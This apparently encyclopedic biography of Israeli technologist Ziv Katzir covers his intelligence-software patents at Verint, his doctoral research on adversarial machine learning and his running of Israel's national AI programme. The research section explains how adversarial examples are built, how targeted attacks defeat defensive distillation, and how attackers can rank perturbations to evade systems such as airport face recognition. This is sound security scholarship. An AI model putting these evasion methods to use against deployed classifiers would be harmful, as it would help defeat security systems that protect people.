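# Ziv Katzir: from machine learning security research to Israel's national AI programme

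## Career in industry, doctorate and appointment

Ziv Katzir is an Israeli technologist who took charge of Israel's national artificial intelligence (AI) programme in about autumn 2021. He ran it from the Israel Innovation Authority, the government agency that funds research and development in industry. Before that, he worked for about 15 years at Verint, a maker of customer-service and intelligence software, and wrote a doctorate on how attackers deceive machine learning systems. He is also listed as a contributor to the first International AI Safety Report, which governments requested at the 2023 Bletchley summit.

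Katzir's route to the job was unusual. He had built a career in software for security agencies, turned to academic research at about forty, and won the post in an open competition. The men who have since taken comparable posts in Israel had different backgrounds. Erez Askal, head of the National AI Directorate in the Prime Minister's Office since October 2025, is a reserve brigadier general whom the office appointed without a competition, according to CTech's *Netanyahu's office takes direct control of Israel's AI policy*. In August 2026, the Israel Innovation Authority (2026) named Assaf Horowitz, a neuroscientist who founded a company, to lead its own AI work. Its statement does not mention Katzir.

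### From school programming to Verint

Nearly everything on record about Katzir's early years comes from his own account in an interview, *The man in charge of AI in Israel predicts professions will disappear* (Karish-Hazony, 2024). He grew up in Netanya, on the coast north of Tel Aviv, and wrote a lot of software at high school. He served in the army as an ordnance officer, in the branch that looks after weapons and vehicles, rather than in the computing and intelligence units that many Israeli technologists come from. He left the army just before the dot-com bubble burst in 2000, when technology companies were still hiring freely, and found a job in the industry based on what he knew, without certificates or diplomas.

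None of his biographies names his first employers or dates his arrival at Verint. The Israel Innovation Authority's *Ziv Katzir*, an undated staff biography, states only that he spent about 15 years there in various technological management posts. He joined in about 2003 if those years ended when he took leave for his doctorate, in about 2018, or in about 2006 if they continued until he moved to the Authority. Either date fits the earliest dated record of him at the company, a patent application of 17 May 2007 on which he is the sole inventor.

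That patent is also the most detailed public account of his own engineering work. In *Network identity clustering*, Katzir (2011) described a way to follow one person through intercepted communications. The same person can appear in network traffic under many identifiers, such as an email address, a chat nickname, a phone number, a handset's serial number or a temporary internet address. Katzir's system monitors communication sessions, extracts these identifiers and groups them into clusters, each representing one user. It then merges two clusters if they share an identifier and the periods in which that identifier was valid overlap.

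Suppose one cluster ties an email address to an IP address between nine and ten o'clock, and another ties a chat nickname to the same IP address from half past nine. The email address and the nickname probably belong to the same person. Without the time check, the system could confuse that person with whoever held the IP address the day before. The links are still guesses, so the method can also score how likely each one is to be right. An analyst can use the merged cluster to track the target's activity and, in some versions, the target's location and relationships with other users. Katzir named intelligence agencies, law enforcement agencies and communication service providers as the users of such systems.

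The European Patent Office's *Method and system for context-aware data prioritization* (2009) describes a second invention, with a priority date of 2 January 2008. The method handles the volume of items from a communication network by ranking them, under rules that depend on the task, before a person looks at them. Patent Leaderboard's *Ziv Katzir*, a compiled list, has seven US patents in his name, granted between 2011 and 2023. Three share one title and two share another, so the list covers four inventions. The group of three concerns data sets from which a program can learn to identify what users are doing, so machine learning had become part of his work in industry too.

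### The Cyber Intelligence division and Cognyte

Katzir's last post at Verint was chief technology officer of its Cyber Intelligence division. He led the division's research, innovation and technology roadmap, according to *Head of the National Program for AI Infrastructure at Israel Innovation Authority*, his lecturer biography from Y-DATA, a data science school where he taught.

The division sold more than the defence against hackers that its name suggests. Verint's *Form 10-K* (2018), its annual report to the US securities regulator, describes the business as security and intelligence data mining software, used in over 100 countries. One product group helped companies detect cyber-attacks. Another extracted intelligence from data captured on communication networks. A third combined the records of different organisations and collected material from social media, the web and the dark web,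 and a fourth brought together cameras, alarms and access controls to guard physical sites. The customers were national security agencies, police forces, operators of airports and power plants, private companies, and telecommunication carriers legally required to help governments gather evidence. Verint told its shareholders that such customers were short of analysts and that it would use AI to automate part of the analysts' work. Machine learning was therefore already part of the division's commercial plans at about the time Katzir left to study the technology's weaknesses.

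Katzir and his official biographies describe his employer differently, but Verint's accounts show that it was the same business. In a first-person piece, ISRAEL21c's *Ziv Katzir*, he called himself the former technology chief of a large Israeli company with 1,500 employees and yearly revenue of about $370 million. The Authority and Y-DATA both place him in a division of Verint, an American company based in Melville, New York.

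| | Yearly revenue | Staff |
|---|---|---|
| Katzir's "large Israeli company" | about $370 million | 1,500 |
| The division, in Y-DATA's biography | roughly $400 million | – |
| Cyber Intelligence, year to January 2016 | $435.4 million | – |
| Cyber Intelligence, year to January 2017 | $356.2 million | – |
| Cyber Intelligence, year to January 2018 | $395.2 million | – |
| All of Verint, year to January 2018 | $1,135.2 million | about 5,200 |

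Verint as a whole was three times too large to be the company he describes. The division fits, and his figure falls between its revenues for the last two of those years, just before his leave. His staff number is too high for Verint's Israeli workforce alone, which was about 1,140 (22 per cent of 5,200), but the division also had development teams in Germany, Brazil, Cyprus, Taiwan, the Netherlands and Bulgaria. Calling it an Israeli company is fair in hindsight. Verint announced in December 2019 that it would split in two, and in May 2020 it formed Cognyte Software Ltd., incorporated in Israel with offices in Herzliya, to take over the intelligence business. In its *Form 20-F/A* (2020), a draft registration for the stock exchange, Cognyte reported over 1,000 government and enterprise customers in more than 100 countries. The separation was complete by 2 February 2021, the date of a report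 on CTech's *Verint* page.

Cognyte warned investors in the same draft that the nature of its products exposed it to political and reputational risk. In December 2022 Norway's Council on Ethics (2022), which advises on the ethics of the country's sovereign wealth fund, concluded from public information that Cognyte's products and services may have enabled serious violations. Several of the states reported to be its customers had been accused of abduction, torture and other abuse of vulnerable groups. The fund had held 0.87 per cent of Cognyte's shares at the end of 2021, worth 79 million Norwegian kroner. The Council's criticism was of the company, and came more than a year after Katzir had joined the Authority and nearly two years after the business had left Verint. His only connection to the company is that he had been a senior executive of the business in its earlier form.

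### The doctorate

Katzir told Karish-Hazony that he took leave at forty to write his dissertation. He was 46 in April 2024, which puts the leave in about 2018. He went to Ben-Gurion University of the Negev, where he already had contacts. In October 2016 Verint and the university's technology company had jointly applied for a patent on a system that assesses people's awareness of security risks by monitoring how they use their computers. Katzir is one of seven inventors on the resulting patent, *System and method for assessing cybersecurity awareness* (Shabtai, Puzis and colleagues, 2019), and several of the others were researchers at the university.

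He studied in the Department of Software and Information Systems Engineering under Yuval Elovici, a specialist in computer security. His subject was adversarial machine learning, the study of inputs altered on purpose to make a model go wrong. Katzir and Elovici posted a first paper, *Detecting Adversarial Perturbations Through Spatial Behavior in Activation Spaces* (2018), that November. A later paper, *Who's Afraid of Adversarial Transferability?* (2021), followed that May, a few months before he changed jobs. The university awarded him the doctorate in 2022 for a thesis that brought this work together, *Applications and Implications of Adversarial Machine Learning* (2022).

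Sources disagree on whether Katzir finished his doctorate before or after he took office. Y-DATA says he joined the Authority after completing it. The Authority says he is "currently wrapping up" his studies, in a biography that already gives his title there. The Authority's version is more likely, since it fits both the date of the award and the estimated date of his appointment. Y-DATA's could still be true in a looser sense if he had done the research, and perhaps submitted the thesis, some months before the university conferred the degree.

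None of Katzir's biographies mentions a degree from before his doctoral studies, though he presumably has one, as doctoral students normally do. Y-DATA credits him with over 12 publications and patents and lists him as the lecturer on its course in adversarial learning. The course was aimed at mid-career and senior professionals with a solid grounding in deep learning, the kind of machine learning that uses many-layered neural networks. It covered topics from early methods of attack and defence to what Y-DATA called the field's main open question, why adversarial examples are so hard to defend against.

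### The Authority, TELEM and a post with several names

A tender for the Authority post appeared during this period. In the Israeli public sector, a tender can mean an open competition for a job. Katzir applied and won. His biographies mention no earlier government position. He later called the Authority post "the most difficult position that I have had in my entire career".

No announcement of the appointment has surfaced, so the start date of about autumn 2021 is an estimate. It is based on a question in Karish-Hazony's interview, published on 1 April 2024, about what Katzir had achieved in his two and a half years there. That figure is round, so he could have started a few months earlier or later.

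The Authority, his new employer, had once funded Verint, his old one. Verint told shareholders that it had benefited from the Authority's research programmes, and that Israeli law barred it from moving technology developed with the grants out of the country without the Authority's permission. The Authority, formerly the Office of the Chief Scientist, uses such grants to support industrial research and keep the results in Israel. High-tech accounts for roughly 20 per cent of Israel's gross domestic product and about 60 per cent of its exports, according to The Jerusalem Post.

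The AI programme belonged to TELEM, the National Infrastructure Forum for Research and Development, rather than to the Authority alone. Through TELEM, the state's research funders plan and pay for things that none of them would build alone, such as a shared supercomputer. Katzir listed six core members for Karish-Hazony. The Authority represents industry, the Planning and Budgeting Committee represents the universities, and the Directorate of Defense Research and Development, known by its Hebrew acronym MAFAT, represents the defence sector. The other three are the science ministry, the finance ministry and the Israel National Digital Agency, which brings technology into public services. Other bodies, including the ministries of justice and foreign affairs, take part without being core members. In his ISRAEL21c piece, Katzir put the total at nine ministries and agencies, and said his role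 was to connect them with academia and the private sector and align their work.

This arrangement accounts for much of the confusion over his title. The Authority's biography lists him as "Head of the National Plan for Artificial Intelligence Infrastructure" and, one line later, as head of the TELEM programme for AI. *Ziv Katzir*, his entry as a member of an expert group at the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), gives both titles. CTech's *There is a severe shortage of AI experts in Israel*, a conference report, has "Program" instead of "Plan", which translation can explain because one Hebrew word covers both. Other sources omit "infrastructure". The Israel Innovation Authority's *Pilot Programs to Attract Foreign AI Talent*, a statement of December 2024, lists him as "Director of the National AI Program", and Ynetnews' *AI is changing fast*, a podcast write-up,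 lists him as head of the national programme for AI.

Katzir's job was broader than the computer purchasing his longer titles suggest, though it did not quite give him the command of Israeli AI policy that the shorter ones imply. TELEM counted computing, Hebrew and Arabic language data, and grants for research students as infrastructure, and Katzir also worked on regulation and ethics. But he had no authority over the ministries and agencies whose money and consent he needed. When Karish-Hazony asked whether he had to fight for his budget, he said the money was there and the hard part was getting all the bodies to move forward together.

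## Research on attacks against machine learning

Researchers call the altered inputs that Katzir studied for his doctorate adversarial examples. Write f for a classifier, x for an input that it labels correctly and δ for a small change. The changed input x + δ is an adversarial example when

f(x + δ) ≠ f(x), with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε.

Here ‖δ‖ is the size of the change, and ε is a limit small enough that a person would not notice it. For images, researchers may measure the size by the number of altered pixels, the overall distance between the two pictures, or the largest change to any one pixel.

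In a targeted attack, the attacker wants the model to give a specific wrong answer, while in a non-targeted attack any wrong answer will do. In a white-box attack, the attacker knows the model's internal parameters. A black-box attacker doesn't, but can train a surrogate model, create adversarial examples against it and try them on the real one. Examples that fool the surrogate often fool the real model too, a tendency researchers call transferability.

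In *Quantifying the resilience of machine learning classifiers used for cyber security*, Katzir and Elovici (2018) proposed a score for comparing how well models withstand manipulation by an attacker. They also suggested building classifiers only from features that an attacker cannot realistically modify. On a malware classification task, ensembles, which combine several models, were more resilient than single models.

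Three further papers, from 2018 to 2021, made the larger claims that attacks leave a detectable trace inside the network, that blocking targeted attacks means losing the ability to learn, and that researchers exaggerate the threat from transferability.

### A trace inside the network

A neural network processes an image in layers, each of which produces a list of numbers called activations. Suppose an attacker alters a picture of a cat so that the network labels it a dog. The picture still resembles a cat, so its activations in the early layers should be close to those of other cat pictures, but by the last layers they must be close to those of dog pictures. *Detecting Adversarial Perturbations Through Spatial Behavior in Activation Spaces* describes a detector that looks for this shift.

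Katzir and Elovici passed normal images through a trained network and compressed each layer's activations to at most 100 numbers. They then built a nearest-neighbour classifier for each layer, which labels a new point by a vote among the five closest known points. Each image therefore receives one label per layer. They used the normal images to estimate how often the label changes between each pair of adjacent layers. The detector scores a new image by adding the logarithms of the probabilities of each change or non-change in its labels. If the label changes between two late layers in one of every hundred normal images, a change there lowers the score by 4.6, while no change lowers it by 0.01. The detector flags an image as adversarial when its score falls below a cutoff.

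They tested it on MNIST, which contains handwritten digits, and CIFAR-10, which contains small colour photographs in ten classes. The attack, a method by Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner that was then among the strongest known, altered every test image so that it would be classified under a randomly chosen wrong label. They reported the results as AUC (area under the curve), the probability that the detector gives a random adversarial image a higher suspicion score than a random normal one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. The detector's AUC was 0.91 on MNIST and 0.92 on CIFAR-10.

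The paper's abstract gives 0.95 for CIFAR-10, but that figure leaves out images that the network already misclassified. Such images also tend to change label in the late layers, and they made up 6.3 per cent of all images and roughly 30 to 40 per cent of the false alarms. This helps explain how the detector works, but anyone running it would not know which images the network had misclassified, so the 0.92 figure is a better guide to its performance.

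A more serious problem is that Katzir and Elovici never tested the detector against an attacker who knew about it; their attack tried to fool only the classifier. They expected the nearest-neighbour step to stop simple attacks on the detector because its output jumps from one label to another, leaving no gradient to show an attacker which way to change the input. But they acknowledged that such an obstacle is not enough for a secure defence.

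*On the Robustness of Deep K-Nearest Neighbors* (2019) soon gave reason to doubt that Katzir's detector would withstand an attacker who knew how it worked. The paper presented a gradient-based attack that used small changes to fool a related defence, which also compares an image's activations with those of its nearest neighbours. Katzir's detector uses the order of the labels as well, so the result does not carry over directly, but it removes the main reason for expecting the detector to survive such an attacker.

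The underlying idea of looking inside the network has lasted better. *A Few Large Shifts* (2025) builds a detector on inconsistency between layers, and *Pulling Back the Curtain* (2025) found that refining the activations improved two earlier layer-based detectors. One combination scored 77 to 89 out of 100 against four attacks on a standard image network, using the F1 measure, which balances missed attacks against false alarms. Looking inside the network also has a clear advantage over checking the final answer, because output scores that take little compute may miss adversarial inputs that the network misclassifies with confidence, as *Learning to Verify* (2026) notes.

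*GraphRectify* (2026) also says that intermediate activations hold useful signals, but that informed attackers have often bypassed detectors that looked reliable. Its final evaluation therefore uses attacks that try to fool the classifier and evade the detector at the same time. Katzir's 2018 results show that attackers leave a trace when they do not try to avoid it, but do not establish whether they could avoid it.

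### The gradient argument

Training a network means computing a loss, a number that measures how wrong its answer is, and adjusting the network's weights to reduce it. The gradient gives the direction of the adjustment. A white-box attacker also uses the gradient, but to adjust the input instead of the weights. The simplest non-targeted attack, the fast gradient sign method, moves every pixel a small step in the direction that raises the loss for the true class. Its targeted version moves every pixel in the direction that lowers the loss for the class the attacker wants.

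Katzir and Elovici (2019), in *Why Blocking Targeted Adversarial Perturbations Impairs the Ability to Learn*, studied a defence called defensive distillation, which tries to hide these gradients. A classifier's last step, the softmax, turns its raw scores (the logits, z) into probabilities:

P_i = e^(z_i) / Σ_k e^(z_k).

Defensive distillation divides the logits by a "temperature", such as 30, during training but not afterwards. The network learns to compensate by producing larger logits, about 15 times larger in their experiment. Without the division, it then gives nearly all the probability to one class.

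The usual loss is L = −log P_true, where P_true is the probability of the correct class. Putting in the softmax gives L = −z_true + log Σ_k e^(z_k), and differentiating by each logit gives

∂L/∂z_i = P_i − y_i,

where y_i is 1 for the class that the loss treats as correct and 0 for every other class.

Suppose the network correctly assigns the true class a probability of P_true = 0.999999. For a non-targeted attack, the gradient on the true logit is 0.999999 − 1 = −0.000001. The other classes share the remaining millionth of probability, so their gradients are tiny too, and the attack gets almost no signal. If the network is even more confident, the gradients become too small for 32-bit arithmetic. A targeted attack computes the loss as if the target class were correct. Because the network is so confident in the true class, P_target is at most 0.000001, and the gradient on the target logit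 lies between −1 and −0.999999, close to the largest magnitude it can have.

Experiments on a two-digit version of MNIST matched the algebra. Distillation blocked most of the simple non-targeted attacks but failed against the simple targeted ones. Katzir and Elovici showed that a much simpler and older targeted attack than Carlini and Wagner's could break distillation, although researchers had attributed the success of Carlini and Wagner's method to its sophistication.

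Katzir and Elovici overstate the defence when they also claim that distillation is "highly effective" against non-targeted attacks. The claim applies to a type of algorithm, but an attacker who will accept any wrong answer can pick a target class and run a targeted attack instead. They also describe an earlier experiment in which non-targeted examples made on an undistilled surrogate fooled a distilled network most of the time, because distillation had hidden the gradient without removing the adversarial examples.

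The paper then makes a much larger claim, that blocking targeted attacks would make a network untrainable. Katzir and Elovici reasoned that getting a trained network to classify a cat as a dog is like retraining it with the class labels swapped. The loss is high, they argued, and a high loss must produce a strong gradient, or the network could never learn from its mistakes. *Gradients Cannot Be Tamed* (Katzir and Elovici, 2021), the journal version, kept this conclusion.

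The algebra is right, but the conclusion does not follow from it. P_i − y_i is only the gradient with respect to the logits. Training multiplies it by the effect of the weights on the logits, while an attack multiplies it by the effect of the input on the logits. A defence can reduce the effect of the input without changing the effect of the weights. A gradient also gives only a direction, and a small step in that direction may not be enough. For example, if the true class leads the target by 10 units and each unit of change to the input reduces that lead by at most 2, an attack needs a change of at least 5. An attacker limited to ε = 1 therefore fails even with a perfect gradient.

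Adversarial training adds adversarial examples to a network's training data. Katzir and Elovici noted that it is hard to scale to large images and that training on weak attacks does not protect against strong ones. Still, networks trained this way keep part of their accuracy under white-box attack. *MALT Powers Up Adversarial Attacks* (2024) explains that AutoAttack, the leading test of robustness, combines targeted and non-targeted attacks.

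Certified defences are a stronger counterexample. They come with a proof that no change below a given size can alter the label of a particular input, whichever algorithm the attacker uses. Randomised smoothing, for example, classifies many noisy copies of an image and takes the most common answer. The margin of the vote determines a radius within which the answer will not change, at a stated level of confidence. These guarantees cover only small changes and reduce accuracy somewhat, but a network that learns and is provably safe within some radius is enough to refute the claim in the 2019 paper's title.

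Recent results also show that some defended networks work as classifiers and weaken stronger attacks. In *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*, Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026) prepared non-targeted attacks on one network and tested them on others. The table compares a basic iterative attack with GRA, a stronger one.

| Network under attack | Errors, basic attack | Errors, GRA |
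|---|---|---|
| VGG-16, undefended | 36.5% | 84.6% |
| Adversarially trained network | 39.7% | 49.7% |
| Network with randomised smoothing | 26.2% | 43.1% |

The rates cover all wrong answers, including any the network would have given without an attack. The attacker had no access to the defended networks, so the table does not test the white-box claim.

Katzir and Elovici suggested resolving their paradox by training a network first, then obstructing its ability to learn without harming its accuracy. That would again hide the gradient, which is weak evidence of security. *A Curious Case of Remarkable Resilience to Gradient Attacks* (2024) describes a network whose fully differentiable front end made it unusually resistant to gradient attacks. It concludes that showing real robustness still requires attacks designed with complete knowledge of the model.

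Researchers at the University of Maryland identified a broad class of problems in which adversarial examples are unavoidable, with limits that depend on the data's distribution and number of dimensions. Their argument does not rely on gradients and may better explain why defence is so hard. Katzir and Elovici (2023) still call the difficulty of defence an open question in their survey chapter in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, as Katzir did in his Y-DATA course.

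### Transferability and the cost of failure

By 2021, studies had found that around 30 to 70 per cent of adversarial examples made on a surrogate model also fooled the target model. *Who's Afraid of Adversarial Transferability?* argues that such averages are the wrong measure for an attacker who has only one chance. Its example is an attacker trying to get past an airport's face recognition system. Katzir and Elovici thought such a person would not accept an 80 per cent chance of success, because it leaves a 20 per cent chance of detection. The attacker needs to know that a particular example will fool the target model. Katzir and Elovici ran four experiments to find out whether that is possible.

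In the first experiment, the attacker knew everything about the target except its parameters. Katzir and Elovici trained a surrogate network on MNIST and made 100 adversarial examples from each of 1,000 images. They tried all 100,000 on 100 target networks with the same design and training data as the surrogate but different random starting weights. On average, an example fooled 8 per cent of the targets, and only 2 per cent gave the same wrong answer as the surrogate. When they repeated the experiment on CIFAR-10 with 10,000 examples and a larger network, the figures were 36 and 23 per cent. Different changes to the same image often fooled different sets of targets.

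The third experiment used two surrogates, again differing only in their starting weights. Matching examples either both succeeded or both failed in 82 per cent of targeted cases and 80 per cent of non-targeted ones. Much of this agreement consisted of shared failures. When Katzir and Elovici excluded the examples that fooled no target, agreement fell to 14 and 27 per cent respectively.

In the last experiment, they tried the MNIST examples on 100 random forests, models that combine many decision trees. The mean transfer rate was 74 per cent, against 8 per cent for the neural networks. The correlation between an example's success on the two kinds of model was only 0.24, so an attacker who tested examples on neural networks would have learned little about which ones would fool the forests. But an attacker who did not know which algorithm the target used would still have succeeded against the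 forests about three times in four. The paper reports no comparison with random noise of the same size, so it is unclear how much of this success was due to the attack and how much to the forests being sensitive to any disturbance.

Katzir and Elovici's choice of attack probably made transfer look weaker than it is. Their method travels along the surrogate's decision boundary, the line where its answer changes, and stops very close to it. An example that has only just crossed one model's boundary will often fall short of another's. A real attacker could push it further across, as long as the change stayed within ε. *Is Robustness the Cost of Accuracy?* (2018) used an iterative gradient attack and found transfer close to 100 per cent between networks of the same family but different depths, whereas Katzir and Elovici's 36 per cent was for networks of identical design. The 2018 study also found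 much lower rates between some families, and that just resizing the image reduced transfer markedly.

In the experiments on MNIST, the standard deviation of the transfer rate was 0.02 among changes to the same image and 0.18 across all examples. Some images transferred well, but most hardly transferred at all, largely regardless of the change. Katzir and Elovici took this as a sign that transfer is local and hard to predict. It also suggests that an attacker who is free to choose the image could test candidates on several laboratory models and keep the one that transfers best.

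*Ranking the Transferability of Adversarial Examples* (2022), by Levy, Amit and colleagues, including Elovici, describes a way to choose the adversarial examples most likely to fool an unseen model. The researchers made examples on one surrogate model and ranked them by how many other surrogates they fooled. Choosing the top-ranked examples raised the transfer rate from about 20 per cent, roughly the rate for random choice, to near the highest level possible, and to 100 per cent in some scenarios. The researchers had in mind an attacker with a single attempt, for example at an airport or a bank. They accepted that such an attacker cannot be certain of success, but showed that good odds are possible. An attacker at an airport still has fewer options than most, since they have only one face and can choose only among changes to it.

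The threat therefore depends on whether a failed attempt would seriously harm the attacker. The 2021 argument is strongest for spies and for anyone who must appear in person. It is weak for someone who can easily submit many items to an automated filter. At a success rate of 8 per cent per attempt, 20 independent attempts would give an 81 per cent chance of at least one success. Real attempts on one model are not fully independent, but the calculation shows how repeated attempts can quickly turn a low average success rate into a practical threat. The paper's conclusion that transferability "is not much of a threat to real-world systems" is too broad for a study of cautious attackers.

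*Not All Datasets Are Born Equal* (Mathov, Levy and colleagues, 2020), with Katzir as third author, describes an attack that depends on transfer between models. It targets models trained on tables of mixed data, such as loan records. The attacker must keep each record plausible and cannot change facts such as a patient's blood type. The usual models for such data are built from decision trees and provide no gradient, so the team trained a neural network as a surrogate, attacked it, and tested the altered records on three tree-based models.

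| Data | Features changed, on average | Success on surrogate | Transfer to tree models | Transfer after adjustment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loan applicants | 2.3 of 52 | 98.2% | 36–38% | 42–48% |
| Intensive-care patients | 3.5 of 126 | 94.4% | 20–27% | 36–61% |
| Airbnb prices | 5.3 of 157 | 99.8% | 14–21% | 30–33% |

The adjusted attack selected which features to change by their importance in the target model, which a true black-box attacker would not know. Mathov and colleagues called the base rates "already high" and transfer "rather persistent". These numbers are compatible with the 2021 paper, since most of the examples failed to transfer and the paper did not claim that every example would fail. The two papers still give different impressions of the danger. A loan applicant who can apply again is more like the attacker with many attempts than like the spy.

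Later work supports Katzir's scepticism where the attacker knows little. Alecci, Conti and Marchiori (2023), in *Your Attack Is Too DUMB*, found that attacks were noticeably less effective when the surrogate and target models differed in data source, class balance or design. Targeted transfer also remains difficult. In *Let the Carrier Carry the Attack* (2026), three methods had average success rates between 21 and 30 per cent across five image classifiers, under a lenient measure that required only that the target class be among the model's five most likely answers.

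How often non-targeted attacks transfer depends heavily on the method. In the benchmark by Wang and colleagues, the basic iterative attack fooled a vision transformer, which is quite different in design from the surrogate, 7.5 per cent of the time, and GRA fooled it 46.3 per cent. Attackers may not need transfer at all, because simple image transformations can also work without optimisation against any model, as *Old Tricks, New Models* (2026) points out.

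The biggest change since 2021 is that many developers now start from a backbone, a large network that someone else has trained and published, and tune it for their own task. Katzir's experiments relied on the target having secret, random starting weights. *With Great Backbones Comes Great Adversarial Transferability* (Arakelyan, Hambardzumyan and colleagues, 2025) cites the 2021 paper approvingly for its view that others overstate the practical threat. Its own experiments covered 352 image classifiers, trained from 21 families of public backbones, and about 20,000 comparisons between surrogates and targets. Even a simple attack that used only the shared backbone beat strong black-box methods and came close to white-box results. Having the backbone's weights was about as useful to the attacker as knowing everything else about how the developer had built the target.

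## Running the national AI programme

When Katzir took charge around autumn 2021, the national AI programme had just received its first funding, about half a billion shekels for the years to 2023. His central office coordinated eight public bodies, which did most of the work. For example, MAFAT, the defence research directorate, developed tools for Hebrew and Arabic, while the Planning and Budgeting Committee awarded scholarships. This division of work helps explain why he found coordination harder than funding.

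### The case for a state programme

Katzir held that Israel was among the leading countries in AI but could not count on staying there. According to the programme's plan, the Israel Innovation Authority's *National Program for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), about a quarter of Israel's high-tech companies were AI companies, but the number of university staff in the field was stagnating, industry lacked experts, and computing power was in short supply. Other leading countries also lacked experts, but the Authority expected the shortage to hurt Israel more because its economy depends so heavily on high-tech.

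Katzir also thought the state should supply what companies and universities could not get for themselves. He explained this most fully when discussing computing at a parliamentary hearing on 9 December 2024, recorded in the Knesset's *פרוטוקול מס' 164 מישיבת הוועדה לענייני ביקורת המדינה* (2024). He said that university researchers and start-ups attempting ambitious work needed a large computing budget and then had to queue behind bigger companies. The programme would therefore help set up a computing facility in Israel and heavily subsidise its use.

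Avigdor Lieberman, a former finance minister, asked whether Israel had decided that it needed a top-class supercomputer, and whether it had the money and electricity for one. Katzir said Israel did not need one of the world's most powerful machines. He said the planned facility was medium-sized by world standards, and that space and electricity would not be a problem. His reply answers the charge of extravagance, but leaves open whether researchers would gain more from a national facility than from help paying for commercial computing.

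In its draft high-tech strategy, *חיזוק ההובלה הגלובלית של ההייטק הישראלי בעידן ה-AI* (2026), the Israel Innovation Authority argued for state action on the grounds that a country must build infrastructure for technologies as broad as electricity or the internet before the market can fully price it. Even if that is true, officials still have to choose the right infrastructure. Karin Mayer Rubinstein, who heads the umbrella organisation of Israel's high-tech industry, told the hearing that officials were talking to themselves and should bring senior industry figures into the decisions.

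### What the budget paid for

Katzir put the budget at NIS 1 billion over six years, in two roughly equal phases. The government decided on the second phase in February 2023, but the participating bodies did not sign their agreement until September 2024. That month the Israel Innovation Authority (2024) announced NIS 500 million for work up to 2027. The new items included a national AI research institute, "moonshot" research projects, a military programme meant to train hundreds of specialists, and access to government data for researchers and companies.

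Sources differ on when the six years began. Katzir told the hearing in December 2024 that the programme was finishing its third year, which would make 2027 its last. In the Authority's plan, it runs from 2021 to 2026.

The language work has the clearest results. Elad Dvir, head of AI at MAFAT, told the hearing that his team had spent more than a year collecting and cleaning text, and had gathered 50 billion words of Hebrew and 2 billion words of the spoken Arabic dialects relevant to Israel. In April 2024 it released an open Hebrew language model, made with the non-profit Dicta and the chip company Intel. It had also produced a translation model for Hebrew and Arabic, more than ten data sets for specific tasks, and a benchmark of how well models handle Hebrew. The programme has supported more than fifty Hebrew and Arabic language projects.

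A contract with Google for another Hebrew model took longer. MAFAT signed it on 31 December 2023, the last day of the first phase. Dvir said most large companies had refused to build a free, open Hebrew model, and that the design had changed three times during the talks with Google. He expected Google's first version in mid-2025 and a larger model from MAFAT the same year.

One person at the hearing objected that ChatGPT already answered in Hebrew. Dvir replied that it cost money and could not run on closed internal networks. These are good reasons for the government and the army to want their own model, but weaker ones for ordinary users, who can keep using ChatGPT. The collected text is useful either way, since any developer needs Hebrew and Arabic data.

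Progress on computing was much slower. By the end of 2023 the programme had used only about 10 per cent of its supercomputing money, according to the state auditors. A tender was open at the time of the hearing, and Katzir expected it to close within weeks. The Authority's plan of April 2025 still listed a shortage of computing among Israel's main challenges. A year later, the Authority's draft strategy listed computing infrastructure among the things the state had paid for, but affordable access for training models was still a goal. No figures have surfaced for how many researchers and start-ups have used subsidised computing.

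Daniel Milbauer, who runs the Planning and Budgeting Committee's AI work, told the Knesset hearing that the programme had allowed the committee to double its doctoral and postdoctoral scholarships and start new ones for master's students. When he had asked the heads of computer science departments what kept them from hiring, they all said they had posts to fill but too few good candidates willing to return from abroad. Scholarships address this only slowly, because a new doctoral student is years away from a university post.

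By December 2024, nine government bodies had won funding for AI projects. The transport ministry planned to use AI to reduce congestion, and the Tax Authority planned to use it to classify goods for customs. More than 20 joint projects between universities and government had also won support. Some of the government projects were under way, but nobody at the hearing reported measured gains for the public.

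The second phase is harder to trace. The ministry had announced the research institute by the time of the hearing, but no opening date has been found. The draft strategy of 2026 proposes an institute for applied research on "physical AI", meaning systems that understand and act in the physical world. The draft also puts the state's investment through TELEM at about NIS 1 billion, which is the whole approved budget. The programme had committed NIS 220 million by the end of 2023, so the billion probably includes money promised but not yet spent.

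### The shortage of experts

Katzir said in Calcalist's *Why AI’s greatest challenge isn’t chips, but people* that a company that wants to develop original AI technology needs staff with a master's degree or, better, a doctorate, plus years of experience. He put the training at 10 to 12 years, followed by three years of work. "You can't make 12 years into three," he said. The headline's comparison with chips makes most sense as a point about time, because a country with enough money can buy computing much faster than it can train researchers.

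The figures came from a report by the Authority and the Samuel Neaman Institute, a policy research centre. They show fewer vacancies at AI companies than in 2023, which seems inconsistent with a shortage. Katzir said companies had stopped looking for beginners and now wanted experienced people. Applying the reported percentages to the totals gives a rough test of his explanation.

| Vacancies at AI companies | 2023 | Latest count |
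|---|---|---|
| All | 3,400 | 2,434 |
| Three or more years' experience | about 1,500 (44%) | about 1,580 (65%) |
| Entry level | about 1,800 (53%) | about 750 (31%) |

The number of vacancies for experienced staff hardly changed. Their share rose mainly because more than half of the entry-level vacancies disappeared. The figures therefore support Katzir's claim that demand for experts had held up, but do not show that it had grown much. The loss of entry-level jobs could also leave fewer experienced staff in later years, because people who cannot find a first job do not gain experience. Katzir recognised part of this problem at a conference reported by CTech, where he said AI would soon be able to replace junior workers, whom he called the nucleus of new innovation.

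Fewer than 1,000 people a year finish advanced research degrees in relevant subjects in Israel, and he said the vacancies equalled two to three years of graduates. If anything, this understated the shortage, because only 300 to 400 of those graduates go into AI. At that rate, filling the 2,434 vacancies would take six to eight years, and filling the 3,628 forecast for two years later would take nine to twelve. These estimates overstate the gap somewhat, since companies also hire from one another and some posts are always empty while people change jobs.

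The forecast is also uncertain. One vacancy in five was for a role outside the established categories, up from 6 per cent in 2023, and Katzir expected job titles to change again within two years. Planning 12 years of training is difficult when jobs change so fast. One of his remedies, which largely avoids this problem, was to retrain graduates in physics, chemistry and mathematics, on the grounds that an AI researcher is a scientist first. Others were scholarships and a military programme that combines service with research for a master's degree.

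The quickest remedy was to bring in people from abroad. On 15 December 2024 the Israel Innovation Authority (2024) approved NIS 7 million for three recruitment schemes meant to attract at least 200 experts in three years. A recruitment company was to run one with India's Tata Consultancy Services. Two non-profits, Gvahim and ScienceAbroad, were to run the other two, which could also bring in returning Israelis and people entitled to immigrate under the Law of Return.

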